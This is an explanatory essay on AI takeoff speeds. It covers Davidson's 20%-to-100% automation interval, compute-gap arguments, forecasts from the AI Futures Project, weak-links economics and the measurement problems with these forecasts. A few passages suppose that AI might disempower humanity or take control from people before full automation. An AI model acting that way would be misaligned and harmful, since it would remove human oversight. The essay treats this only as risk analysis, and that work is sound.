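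Steady progress so far is only weak evidence against this view, since the neutron multiplication factor also rises smoothly toward one. AI already does a good deal of paid programming while failing at much other work, which counts against the simplest version, in which a single threshold separates useless AI from AI that can do everything, but another threshold could still lie ahead. The comparison also doesn't show how long takeoff would last. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* points out that even Yudkowsky's earlier and longer treatment, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, does not argue for a takeoff of weeks rather than years.

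A jump could also come from a new method that works far better than current ones, and someone might find it using existing chips.

Paul Christiano responds to the chimpanzee argument by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for engineering. Their ancestors survived by finding food and mates, so a capacity for engineering could build up almost unused until some further change brought it into use all at once. But AI developers test every system for useful abilities and sell the ones they find, so they would probably notice and exploit a weak engineering ability long before it became strong.

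Davidson thought of a version of the argument that avoids this reply. In it, evolution selects animals for speed and produces cheetahs and falcons, and then, by coincidence, humans, who run slowly but go on to build cars and rockets. Even though selection was for speed from the start, a very different kind of animal overtakes all the fast ones. AI developers might likewise spend years improving one kind of system, only for another kind to overtake it within months.

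This persuaded Davidson only a little. Nobody has observed such an evolutionary history, and even if it had happened, it would be a single example. Evolution is also more like one enormous training run than like AI research, in which people compare many experiments and build on the results. He judged evidence of this kind two to three times as likely in a world where a new technique can suddenly transform AI as in one where it can't. That would raise a probability of 3%, for example, to between 6% and 9%.

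Davidson still puts the probability of a large jump around human level at only about 6%. At half an order of magnitude a year, a jump equal to ten years of progress would cover five orders of magnitude, more than his best guess for the whole gap. He says only that he finds the specific arguments for jumps unconvincing. Christiano's reply considerably weakens the chimpanzee argument, but it does not rule out developers finding a new method by accident.

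The Full Takeoff Model cannot settle this, because it places every AI on a single scale of effective compute and lets algorithms improve only as research accumulates. It can approximate a threshold by making the gap between the effective compute needed for 20% and 100% automation very narrow. If full automation took only three times the effective compute of 20% automation, developers could cross the gap in about a year, with effective compute growing by half an order of magnitude a year. But a new method might cut the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in a month, and no setting of the model's inputs produces a drop that fast.

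Even if AGI suddenly became cheap to train, the interval might not be zero by Davidson's definition, which requires enough chips to replace everyone. If the world had too few chips, as it might, going from 20% to 100% automation would mean running roughly five times as many copies. The interval would then depend on how fast people could build chips or reduce the computing power each copy needs.

### Automating AI research first

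The interval could be very short even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before most other work because there is plenty of code to learn from, the work involves little handling of physical objects, and researchers know their own tasks well.

By the time AI can do 20% of the wider economy's tasks, it may be doing most AI research. At the toy model's average of half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. If automated researchers made progress ten times as fast from the start, crossing it would take under ten months. The tenfold figure is only an illustration, and a shortage of chips for experiments could keep the real speed-up much lower.

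Davidson gives a median of five years instead of three for tasks in AI research alone, so a takeoff that looked three years long from outside could last five years for someone inside an AI company.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has built the most detailed model of this process. It released the model in December 2025 and has revised it since.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
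|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | All the coding at a leading AI company, which would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | All AI research, so that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the company's top researcher by twice as much as that person exceeds the median one |
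| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

An automated coder lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company still needs chips to run them. Further progress depends largely on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, taste improves as effective compute grows, and better taste makes each experiment more productive.

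The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, went from full coding automation to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that real progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. At 65%, the same takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

With Eli Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 model gave a 26% chance of going from AC to ASI in under a year and a 43% chance of under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. His median was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half. In August 2026 the group lowered its estimate of the chance of very fast takeoffs, because developers have to train a new system before they can benefit from better algorithms.

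Their expected dates moved earlier over the same period. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC had shifted from late 2029 to mid-2028 because AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected.

A larger change followed in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by forecasting that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts imply that, in many of the futures they consider, TED-AI arrives only months after SAR.

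Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by that month, and they reached no firm conclusion about why. The miss is a reason both to take faster progress seriously and to distrust precise durations from the same model.

### Why these durations are not the interval

None of these figures measures the time from 20%-AI to 100%-AI. AC means automating all programming, which earns only a small part of the world's pay. AI could reach 20% of all cognitive tasks well before or well after AC. Suppose AC arrives in January 2028 and TED-AI arrives eighteen months later, in July 2029, marking the end of the interval. The interval is two and a half years if 20%-AI arrives in January 2027, but only six months if it arrives in January 2029.

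TED-AI also differs from 100%-AI in that it must match top experts, while Davidson requires only the level of a human professional. But the group's formal test covers 95% of remote jobs in the United States, and it requires only enough chips to do a tenth of those jobs at once. The model has no milestone for AI that can do 20% of the economy's tasks, and it derives general abilities only roughly from abilities in AI research.

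Critics disagree most about that last step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that a company with an SAR would use it to build TED-AI quickly, though he puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, replies that METR studied only the automation of AI research. People who expect slower progress mostly think that other fields will hold AI back, for example because developers must collect data in them, and METR's findings don't bear on that. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but does not claim to have settled the matter. He also suspects that Anthropic's researchers had more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration.

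Tadepalli is right about what the evidence covers, but a bottleneck outside AI research would not necessarily lengthen the interval. If the bottleneck delayed the automation of nearly all other work, 20%-AI would come late too, and the interval might still be short. The interval would be longer if AI quickly learned a fifth of the economy's tasks and then made little progress on the rest.

### Less warning than the interval suggests

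Even an interval of three years could leave people much less time to respond, because clear warnings of danger might come only after 20%-AI, and AI might be able to disempower humanity before 100%-AI. In Davidson's model, investors recognize AI's value earlier, at 6% of tasks, but they could do so without seeing any danger. Because progress accelerates, the early part of the interval lasts longer than the late part, so a warning that comes well after 20%-AI would reduce the time to respond more than a danger that comes equally far before 100%-AI.

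In an invented case, the gap is four OOMs and each takes half as long to cross as the one before (1.6 years, then 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2), so the full interval is three years. If the warning comes after the first OOM and the danger one OOM before the end, people have 1.2 years between the warning and the danger. The late warning removes 1.6 years from the interval and the early danger removes only 0.2. If people are convinced only when AI's effects show up in the economy, and firms take a year to adopt it, the warning comes a year later and about ten weeks remain.

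Davidson thinks AI that could kill everyone might arrive before AI actually adds $10 trillion a year to world output. One reason is that AI companies might use their best systems to improve AI instead of selling them.

There are also reasons to expect useful warnings earlier. Developers train AI to do valuable work, not to seize power, and people will be trying to prevent it from seizing power. Companies that keep their best systems for research will still want to sell something to raise money, and their competitors may specialise in selling. Partly for these reasons, Davidson gives only about a 15% chance that dangerous AI will arrive before AI's yearly impact reaches $3 trillion.

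Warnings can also come from outside the economy. METR's findings came from inside one company and changed several forecasters' minds within days. Mowshowitz argues that many of those people should have changed their minds months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. If he is right, even people who follow AI closely can take months to react, which would use up much of the 1.2 years in the example.

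By then, Christiano was among those expecting very fast progress. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months and called for a pause. His reply to the chimpanzee argument is consistent with this, because progress without jumps can still be very fast.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's interval ends when AI reaches human level at the tasks it covers. He defines superintelligence as AI that very significantly surpasses people at about 100% of those tasks, and his best guess is that it would follow AGI in less than a year unless people chose to go slower. People would have only that time to get used to somewhat superhuman AI before facing something much more capable.

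His main reason is the amount of research that AGI could do. In a rough calculation, he supposes that 20,000 good researchers now take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, or 40,000 researcher-years. He assumes that a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, so it would take four million researcher-years.

He then supposes that training AGI takes 10³² FLOP over four months, which requires chips that perform about 10²⁵ operations a second. A tenth of those chips could run about 100 million copies at 10¹⁶ operations a second each. If each copy does as much as one researcher, the first doubling takes:

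4 million researcher-years ÷ 100 million researchers = 0.04 years

That is about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to about a month. The copies would also need no sleep and might think much faster than people. AI that fell short of AGI could already have sped up chip design and manufacturing, so the supply of computing power might be growing quickly too.

The calculation assumes that 100 million researchers achieve 5,000 times as much as 20,000 do, which is very generous. Davidson acknowledges that software progress may have become harder still, or may have to wait for expensive experiments and training runs that last months. If AGI took less than about 10²⁸ FLOP to train, there might also be too few chips to run enough copies. He still expects superintelligence within a year. But if each training run takes four months, only three can be done in a row in that time, so either each run must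 bring a very large improvement or much of the progress must come without retraining.

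## The case for an interval of decades

People who expect AI to take decades to transform work may mean that AI will need decades to learn the hardest tasks, or that employers will need decades to make use of AI that can already do them. The interval is the time between two levels of ability, so a slow rise in ability lengthens it directly. Slow adoption lengthens it only if AI has to be in use before it can improve.

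### Why the last tasks might take decades to learn

Davidson made the strongest case he could for a slow takeoff, although he does not expect one. He first supposes that developers can train AI to do work worth trillions of dollars a year by giving it problems that take a few seconds of thought, but that the rest of the economy's work requires practice on problems that take months. A month is about 260,000 times as long as ten seconds, so if the computing power needed for training rises in proportion to the length of the problems, the longer ones would require over five orders of magnitude more.

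Progress in language models could also suggest a wide gap. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times as much computing power as GPT-2, and someone who found the improvement modest would expect to need many more increases of that size. Three would add up to more than seven orders of magnitude.

Davidson's main argument uses the difficulty of AGI to limit the size of the gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AGI. The case for slow takeoff instead infers the difficulty of AGI from the size of the gap. If AI that can do 20% of tasks takes at least 10²⁷ FLOP to train, and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, then AGI takes at least 10³⁵ FLOP.

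A long interval also requires slow growth in effective compute. Growth could be slow because chip factories are hard to build, chip research may be running out of easy improvements, and better algorithms may depend on better chips. In Davidson's toy model, effective compute grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year once the largest training run can no longer take a bigger share of the world's chips. Suppose the gap is eight OOMs, and taking a bigger share of chips covers one of them. The other seven would take about 17 years at that rate, or 35 years at half that rate.

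The best historical evidence for this view is that AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and checkers. These games are narrow problems with fixed rules, so anyone who forecasts that AI will cross the human range in most paid work within ten years needs to explain why progress would be faster there.

Davidson suggests several explanations. Game programs long relied on hand-written rules, which seem to improve more slowly than machine learning. Investment in them also grew more slowly, and they did not speed up their own development. The human range in games also includes beginners, while employers mostly pay people who are already competent. AI crossed the professional range much faster than the full range. This last point resolves much of the conflict, but not all of it, and Davidson considers the question very important for further research.

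### Whether a wide gap is enough

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that takeoff would not be extremely long even if there were a very wide gap between AI with noticeable effects on the economy and AI that can automate all of it. The widest plausible gap they had seen proposed was about ten orders of magnitude. They think developers would cross it fairly quickly because of growth in the number of chips, the quality of chips and the efficiency of algorithms. They call a delay of 80 years implausible and consider 30 to 40 years about the slowest possible.

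The toy model gives a rough check. If the growing share of chips covers one OOM of the gap and progress through the other nine runs at 0.4 OOMs a year, people could cross the gap in about 22 years without help from AI. AI's help would cut this to nine years if it shortened the crossing by a factor of 2.5, Davidson's overall estimate, or to 13 years if the factor were 1.7, as in one of his slower scenarios. For the crossing to last 40 years, effective compute would have to grow by only a quarter of an OOM a year, which is slower than Davidson expects from human effort alone.

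Erdil and Besiroglu also measure a longer period than Davidson does. Theirs probably starts before 20%-AI, and it ends only when AI can also do physical work. They think the most plausible cause of a long delay is robotics, which might need a great deal of computing power, data and research. Such a delay would lengthen Davidson's interval if it came from the software that decides how a robot's hands should move, because he counts that as cognitive, but not if it came from building the hands.

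Their conclusion fits Davidson's finding that an interval of more than ten years requires AGI to be very hard to train. But it doesn't independently support that finding, because they base their view of the gap partly on his work and Cotra's. Someone who thinks both forecasts underestimate the hardest tasks has little reason to accept 40 years as a limit.

### Obstacles that delay both milestones

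In late 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist with only about 5% of jobs over the next decade, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. If he is right, 20%-AI is probably at least a decade away. But his estimate does not cover how long it would then take to go from 20% to 100%.

Other reasons to expect slower progress also have more bearing on when AI arrives than on how long the interval lasts.

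| Obstacle | How it slows AI | Effect on the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worse training data | AI-written text fills the internet, and copyright rulings put other text off limits | Longer if the later tasks depend more on new data |
| Weak abstract reasoning | Employers cannot trust AI with safety-critical work until someone finds a new method | Longer if AI can do a fifth of tasks without that method |
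| Smaller economic gains | Less money goes into chips and research | Longer, because most of the gains come after 20%-AI |
| Duplicated research | Extra researchers add less than their numbers suggest | Longer, though part of the delay comes before 20%-AI |
| A Chinese invasion of Taiwan | Other chipmakers take about 20 months to catch up with TSMC | Longer only if the invasion affects chip supplies during the interval |

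The Full Takeoff Model accounts for duplicated research by raising research effort to a power, normally 0.7, so that doubling the effort produces about 62% more progress. At a power of 0.1, a severe penalty for duplication, doubling the effort produces only 7% more. With Davidson's other best guesses unchanged, lowering the power to 0.1 moves the date of full automation from 2040 to 2045. The interval lengthens by less than five years if some of that delay comes before 20%-AI.

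Weak reasoning could do more to lengthen the interval, because AI might be able to do a fifth of the economy's tasks many years before a breakthrough lets it do the rest. In 2023, critics could cite studies in which language models failed at abstraction and common sense. AI has since improved rapidly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, so a general inability to reason no longer looks like the obstacle. But AI could still be unreliable at long, poorly defined work.

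### If AI has to learn on the job

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world slowly, and expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, divides the process into four stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Experience in the later stages guides the earlier ones. If AI can improve only by learning from real use, people must adopt each generation before the next can be developed, so slow adoption lengthens the interval itself.

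Self-driving cars are the main example. AlphaZero, an AI from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any human in about three hours, because it could learn by playing against itself. Waymo's cars had to learn on real roads, and when Second Thoughts made the comparison, they still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow after some 20 years of development. The three hours cover only AlphaZero's final training run, which followed decades of research on computer chess, but the example still shows how much faster AI can learn when it does not need real-world testing.

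Much of the knowledge AI would need at work is not available in a laboratory, because firms keep some of it secret and some exists only in the habits of their staff. Tests can also mislead developers. A tool for predicting sepsis did well in trials by its maker, the health software company Epic, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. To go beyond existing knowledge, AI may also need experiments on people or institutions, which societies will not let it run as fast as it could.

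This argument is persuasive for medicine, driving and much of management. It applies less to mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. AI might therefore reach 20% automation quickly by doing work that is easy to check, then take much longer to automate the rest. However, AI that became very good at programming might also gain general skills, such as planning, and so have less to learn in each workplace.

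Some of the essay's other predictions have less bearing on the interval. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, this need not lengthen the interval, which ends when AI matches a human professional. They also expect people to go on supervising AI. AI would still count as able to do the supervision if people kept the job only out of caution, but not if it made too many mistakes to work unsupervised.

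Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more weight on adoption. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this as a reason to look for faster ways to test drugs safely, not as proof that AI will have little effect.

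Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. This is the best recent evidence for a long interval, because much valuable work is open-ended. But a wide gap today is not evidence that closing it will take decades, and they don't estimate how long it will take.

### Weak links

Even AI that could do every cognitive task might raise output only modestly at first. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, explain this with a model in which production needs many different tasks, and more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the tasks that hold production back "weak links". If every task but one had unlimited output, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

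Suppose machines become infinitely productive at one group of tasks and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of:

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of national income that pays for those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and the tasks are weak links when σ is below one. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

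Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so with this elasticity, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. If cognitive work accounts for a third of the economy, automating all of it with infinite productivity would raise output by only about 18%, because the other two thirds would limit total output. With an elasticity of 0.5, the gain would be 50%.

The 18% leaves out anything the replaced workers might produce in other jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar formula but assume that all the people and equipment freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies the gain by a further 1 ÷ (1 − s). For cognitive work, this would raise it from 18% to nearly 80%. That is an upper limit, since many former accountants would not do well as electricians, but 18% is probably too low.

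With either figure, AI could reach 100% on Davidson's measure before the economy looked completely different, so weak links are mainly a reason to expect economic effects to lag behind AI's abilities. They could also lengthen the interval by limiting how much partly automated research speeds up AI progress.

Jones and Tonetti then project growth over time in a model where automation produces new ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate. In their faster case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

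Their history of automation can also support a simple argument for a very long interval. They asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each period, a step they describe as "heroic". By these estimates, people did 28% of tasks in 2000 and 19% in 2023, a fall of about 1.7% a year. At that pace, machines would take over 20% of the remaining tasks in 13 years and 90% in 135, an interval of more than 120 years. At the 4% a year of the computer-industry case, the interval would be 52 years.

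Jones and Tonetti do not predict this, because automation speeds up in their model. Their figures also include physical work, and they record when machines replaced people, not when machines first could have. More importantly, each past machine did only a few things, while developers are trying to build AI that can learn almost any job. The historical rate is a reasonable starting point for someone who doubts that developers will succeed, but it is not evidence for that doubt.

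The main disagreement about these projections is how soon automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the economists' fastest case as 13% growth by 2040. The post predicts at least 30% by then because it expects automation to come earlier than the economists assume. The weak-links model can't be used to resolve this because its pace of automation is based on the past.

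Weak links also make growth speed up towards the end. If AI takes over one more percentage point of tasks every year, each point raises output by more than the one before, because fewer tasks are left to hold back production. With an elasticity of 0.5, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula implies that going from 20% to 21% automation raises output by less than 3%, while going from 90% to 91% raises it by 23%. Even an interval of 80 years could therefore end with several years of very fast growth.

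A weak link can also hold back a single kind of work. Suppose writing code takes half the time needed to release a program, and deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it take the other half. If AI wrote the code instantly and people did the rest as before, the same people could release at most twice as many programs. The remaining tasks are mostly cognitive too, so AI would have to learn them before it reached 100% automation.

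History suggests that such limits matter for a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the US would have lost 87% of its business productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950. The figure is based on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, and it falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1.

### How long employers take to use AI

Adoption has often been very slow. Electricity took decades to have its full effect because businesses had to redesign their buildings and the way they worked. The economist Michael Webb told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a technology that a single company took 90 years to adopt fully after full automation was invented, even though the company was a monopoly and could do as it liked. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

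Even much quicker adoption could take far longer than the interval. Suppose 20%-AI arrives in 2030 and 100%-AI in 2033, but firms use AI for 20% of tasks in 2032 and for 95% in 2042. For nine of those ten years, firms would be adopting AI that could already do every task.

A capable AI could help firms adopt it, which electricity could not. It could learn a firm's existing procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff, so the employer would have less to change. New companies could also build their whole business around AI and take customers from slower rivals. Davidson expects competition to limit delays in strategically important fields, and thinks AI well above human level might remove the remaining barriers, either by speeding up adoption or by taking control from people.

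Governments could still hold adoption back, for example by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courts. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent very rapid growth for several decades, because any country that allowed the technology would gain so much. Britain once tried to keep its industrial technology to itself by banning the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery. People smuggled out machines and plans anyway, and Britain gave up the bans in the 1840s. This suggests that countries cannot keep a technology to themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they cannot limit its use at home, since governments have restricted nuclear power quite successfully.

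Slow adoption would give workers and institutions more time to adjust, but it would not protect people from every danger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the risks sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI that was far better than people at programming could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before most firms had found a use for it.

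## The case that the interval cannot be forecast

Forecasts of a few months, three years or several decades all assume that the interval has a definite length. Some critics object to such forecasts because they think the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate is too poorly defined to use for measuring a duration. Others accept the definition but think nobody knows enough to say how fast the share will rise. Davidson himself raised many of these objections in an appendix to the *Takeoff speeds report* and did not claim to have answered them all.

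### New work and old weights

The economist Autor (2021) points out that the computer industry, air travel and television did not exist a century ago. New industries like these have since employed vast numbers of people. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned from them in 2020, so a task invented in 2030 has no weight. AI could therefore reach 100% automation on this measure while many people still earned a living from work that did not exist in 2020.

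Davidson accepts a rough estimate that machines have taken over more than 70% of the tasks people did in 1700. By that estimate, today's economy would count as more than 70% automated if task weights were fixed in 1700, although most adults still have jobs.

Davidson replies that the effect of automation on growth depends on its speed. In the growth models he has studied, automating 90% of tasks raises output per person at least tenfold. That might mean growth of about 1% a year if it took 300 years, but it would mean more than 20% if it took ten. This explains why past automation did not cause explosive growth, but not what the percentage of tasks automated means once the list of tasks has changed.

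The weights also become outdated for tasks that already existed. Davidson gives the example of AI automating therapy and providing 100 times as much of it. The price would fall, so the value of the therapy industry would rise less than 100-fold. He defines a task's weight more exactly as the percentage by which output would have risen in 2020 if people had done 1% more of that task. Once therapy is abundant, 1% more of it adds very little, but therapy keeps its 2020 weight. If AI automated tasks that accounted for 20% of pay in 2020, and their share of the economy's spending on work then fell to 5%, AI would have automated 20% of tasks by the old weights and 5% by the new ones.

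Updating the weights every year would cause a worse problem. Employers stop paying people for work they have automated, so a measure based on current wages would fall whenever firms adopted AI. It might stay low until almost no paid work was left. With fixed weights, the measure at least rises as AI improves.

The *Takeoff speeds report* handles new tasks with what Davidson calls a "dodge". In his model, the tasks AI cannot do become more important as the others become cheap. A new job for people can count as a new use of one of those tasks, so anyone who expects many such jobs can strengthen this effect. Their estimate of the computing power needed for AGI should also cover the new tasks. For new kinds of work that AI makes possible, Davidson suggests weakening the effect. Someone who expects both kinds of new work would have to adjust the same number in opposite directions. Davidson likes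 the dodge but admits that the objection makes the percentage "less useful and meaningful" to him.

Fixed weights are a serious problem for forecasts of a long interval but a minor one if the forecast is short. Autor's industries took decades to grow. In three years, people would have little time to create new occupations, and AI that could do every job of 2020 could probably learn most of the new ones too. Over thirty years, new work might become a large part of the economy.

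### Where the count starts and stops

Davidson calls his starting point fairly arbitrary, and the choice of end point matters at least as much. Suppose AI's abilities rise like this:

| Start of year | Cognitive tasks AI could readily automate |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% |
| 2033 | 20% |
| 2035 | 50% |
| 2036 | 95% |
| 2039 | 100% |

Takeoff lasts six years by Davidson's measure, which runs from 20% to 100% automation. It lasts nine years if the count starts at 10% and four if it starts at 50%. If the count stops at 95%, takeoff lasts three years from 20% and one year from 50%. People who agree about the AI could therefore call the same takeoff fast or slow, depending on which thresholds they use.

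The end point is especially unreliable because it depends on when AI can do the hardest task. If AI could do 20% of tasks in 2033 and 95% in 2036, but could not do one obscure task until 2050, the interval would be 17 years, even though going from 20% to 95% took only three. Davidson often writes "~100%", which allows for a few remaining tasks, but he doesn't say how many. The problem hardly arises in the Full Takeoff Model, which assumes that AI gets through the last few per cent very quickly. People who expect a long tail of difficult tasks will reject that assumption.

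Definitions have large effects in surveys too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines. Even different wordings of a single definition moved the answers by 10 to 15 years. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Bio Anchors and now works at METR, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that if someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple their median timeline.

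However, a threshold set by convention can still be useful. Doctors choose the temperature that counts as a fever, and the length of a fever depends on their choice, but the patient's temperature is real. Similarly, a forecaster can predict the whole automation curve and let others choose the end points. Davidson's simulations produce such a curve. Arbitrary end points are mainly a reason not to compare headline figures that use different ones.

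### What an employer could do in a year

Whether AI can "readily" automate a task depends on what employers could profitably change within a year, and so on more than the AI.

The percentage depends partly on prices. Suppose AI can do a clerk's work using $30 of computing an hour, and the clerk costs $40. If a rush for chips doubles the price of computing, the AI costs $60 an hour and replacing the clerk no longer saves money. The clerk's tasks then drop out of the percentage, though the AI is as capable as before. Laws can also affect the percentage. If a country requires a doctor to approve every prescription, no hospital there can replace the doctor within a year, however well the AI prescribes. The definition leaves unclear whether to count that task. It also doesn't specify how much effort to assume, and a thousand engineers can change far more in a year than ten can.

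Automating one task can also make others easier to automate. A firm that automates its orders will probably tidy up its records, which makes its invoices easier to automate. In the Full Takeoff Model, what AI can do depends only on how it was trained. Davidson agrees that this is a flaw, and thinks that fixing it would make very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. A sudden jump from few tasks to all of them would be harder because nobody would have prepared the neighbouring tasks, while decades of partial automation would make the remaining tasks easier. He left the effect out because it would complicate the model a lot and his uncertainty about training requirements was already very large.

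He also argues that a quantity can be hard to measure without being meaningless. In principle, researchers could go through the tasks each person does and ask whether AI could do them with limited engineering. They would have to make many arbitrary judgements but could still reach rough conclusions. This argument supports statements such as "AI can do far more than 1% of tasks but far less than half" well, but it gives weaker support to a duration in years. In the invented example above, AI takes three years to go from 10% to 20%, so researchers who disagreed about whether it had reached 15% or 20% could differ by more than a year about when takeoff began.

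### A scale taken from a growth model

Davidson concedes that his capability measures might be "made-up concepts derived from a growth model", and suggests that anyone worried about this treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale on which AI improves from its present level to AGI. Such a scale might be enough for studying how investment and automation interact, but it doesn't specify what AI will be able to do at each end of the three years, which anyone who has to prepare for takeoff needs to know.

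Effective compute, which determines the percentage in the model, has a similar problem because it treats every better algorithm as a multiplier on computing power. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a chess test of this idea, commissioned by Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, that compared Fritz, a program from 1998, with Stockfish from 2021. Stockfish could match Fritz with about 1/100 of its computing power when both had little, and with about 1/500 when Fritz had 100 times more. The multiplier therefore depends on how much computing power the programs have.

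The difference is far larger in the other direction. Fritz would have needed more than ten billion times as much computing power to play as well as Stockfish. If AI research in general is like this, a new algorithm can achieve what no realistic amount of computing power could have achieved with older ones. Davidson acknowledges that a better account of software progress might imply that 10³⁶ FLOP would not have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms.

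Effective compute still has some use despite the chess results. The difference between 100 and 500 is less than one order of magnitude, which is small compared with Davidson's range of one to eight orders of magnitude for the gap. But the concept works best for describing how known things can be done with less compute, and the interval is about AI learning to do new things.

### Guessed inputs

Even if everyone accepted the definitions, the forecast would depend on numbers that nobody knows. The Full Takeoff Model has sixteen main inputs and about fifty others, according to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. To find out which matter most for takeoff speed, Davidson moved each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while keeping the rest fixed. He ranked them as follows.

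1. The computing power needed to train AGI.
2. The effective compute gap.
3. How much less than double the progress comes from doubling the research effort.
4. How much software improves for a given amount of research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than other work.
6. How much the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back research.
7. How far AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer.

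Nobody can observe the first two directly, because nobody has trained AGI. Together, the inputs can produce very different intervals. When Davidson keeps AGI at medium difficulty, the interval ranges from 0.4 years with aggressive values for the other inputs to 27 years with conservative ones. The date of full automation also varies widely. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *review report of davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* found that it came in 2027 with the website's aggressive settings and in 2040 with its best guesses, although both used the same penalty for duplicated research.

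The inputs probably don't all lie at the same end of their ranges, which is one reason to prefer Davidson's 10,000 random runs to these extreme cases. The runs show what follows from his uncertainty about each input, but they don't test whether his ranges or equations are right.

This much freedom makes Alexander suspicious of forecasts of when AI will arrive. He thinks modellers tend to end up with whatever date is in fashion, without meaning to, because they reconsider the inputs when a result looks strange until it looks sensible. When Alexander wrote in 2023, the prevailing opinion was that human-level AI would come in the 2030s or early 2040s. Davidson's median of 2043 fitted that opinion well, though Alexander allows that the model might simply be good.

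He is less suspicious of the three-year interval. He argues that there was no prevailing opinion about the length of takeoff for Davidson to match, and that the result sounds crazy, which suggests that nobody adjusted the model to get it.

This argument is only partly convincing. Alexander himself describes Davidson's work as one side's contribution to a long dispute between Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute over whether AI will arrive gradually or suddenly. Davidson's colleagues had opinions about takeoff, even if they had not settled on a number of years. The date and the interval also depend on the same inputs. A lower training requirement for AGI makes the date earlier and the interval shorter, so an author who adjusted that input to get a fashionable date would also change the interval.

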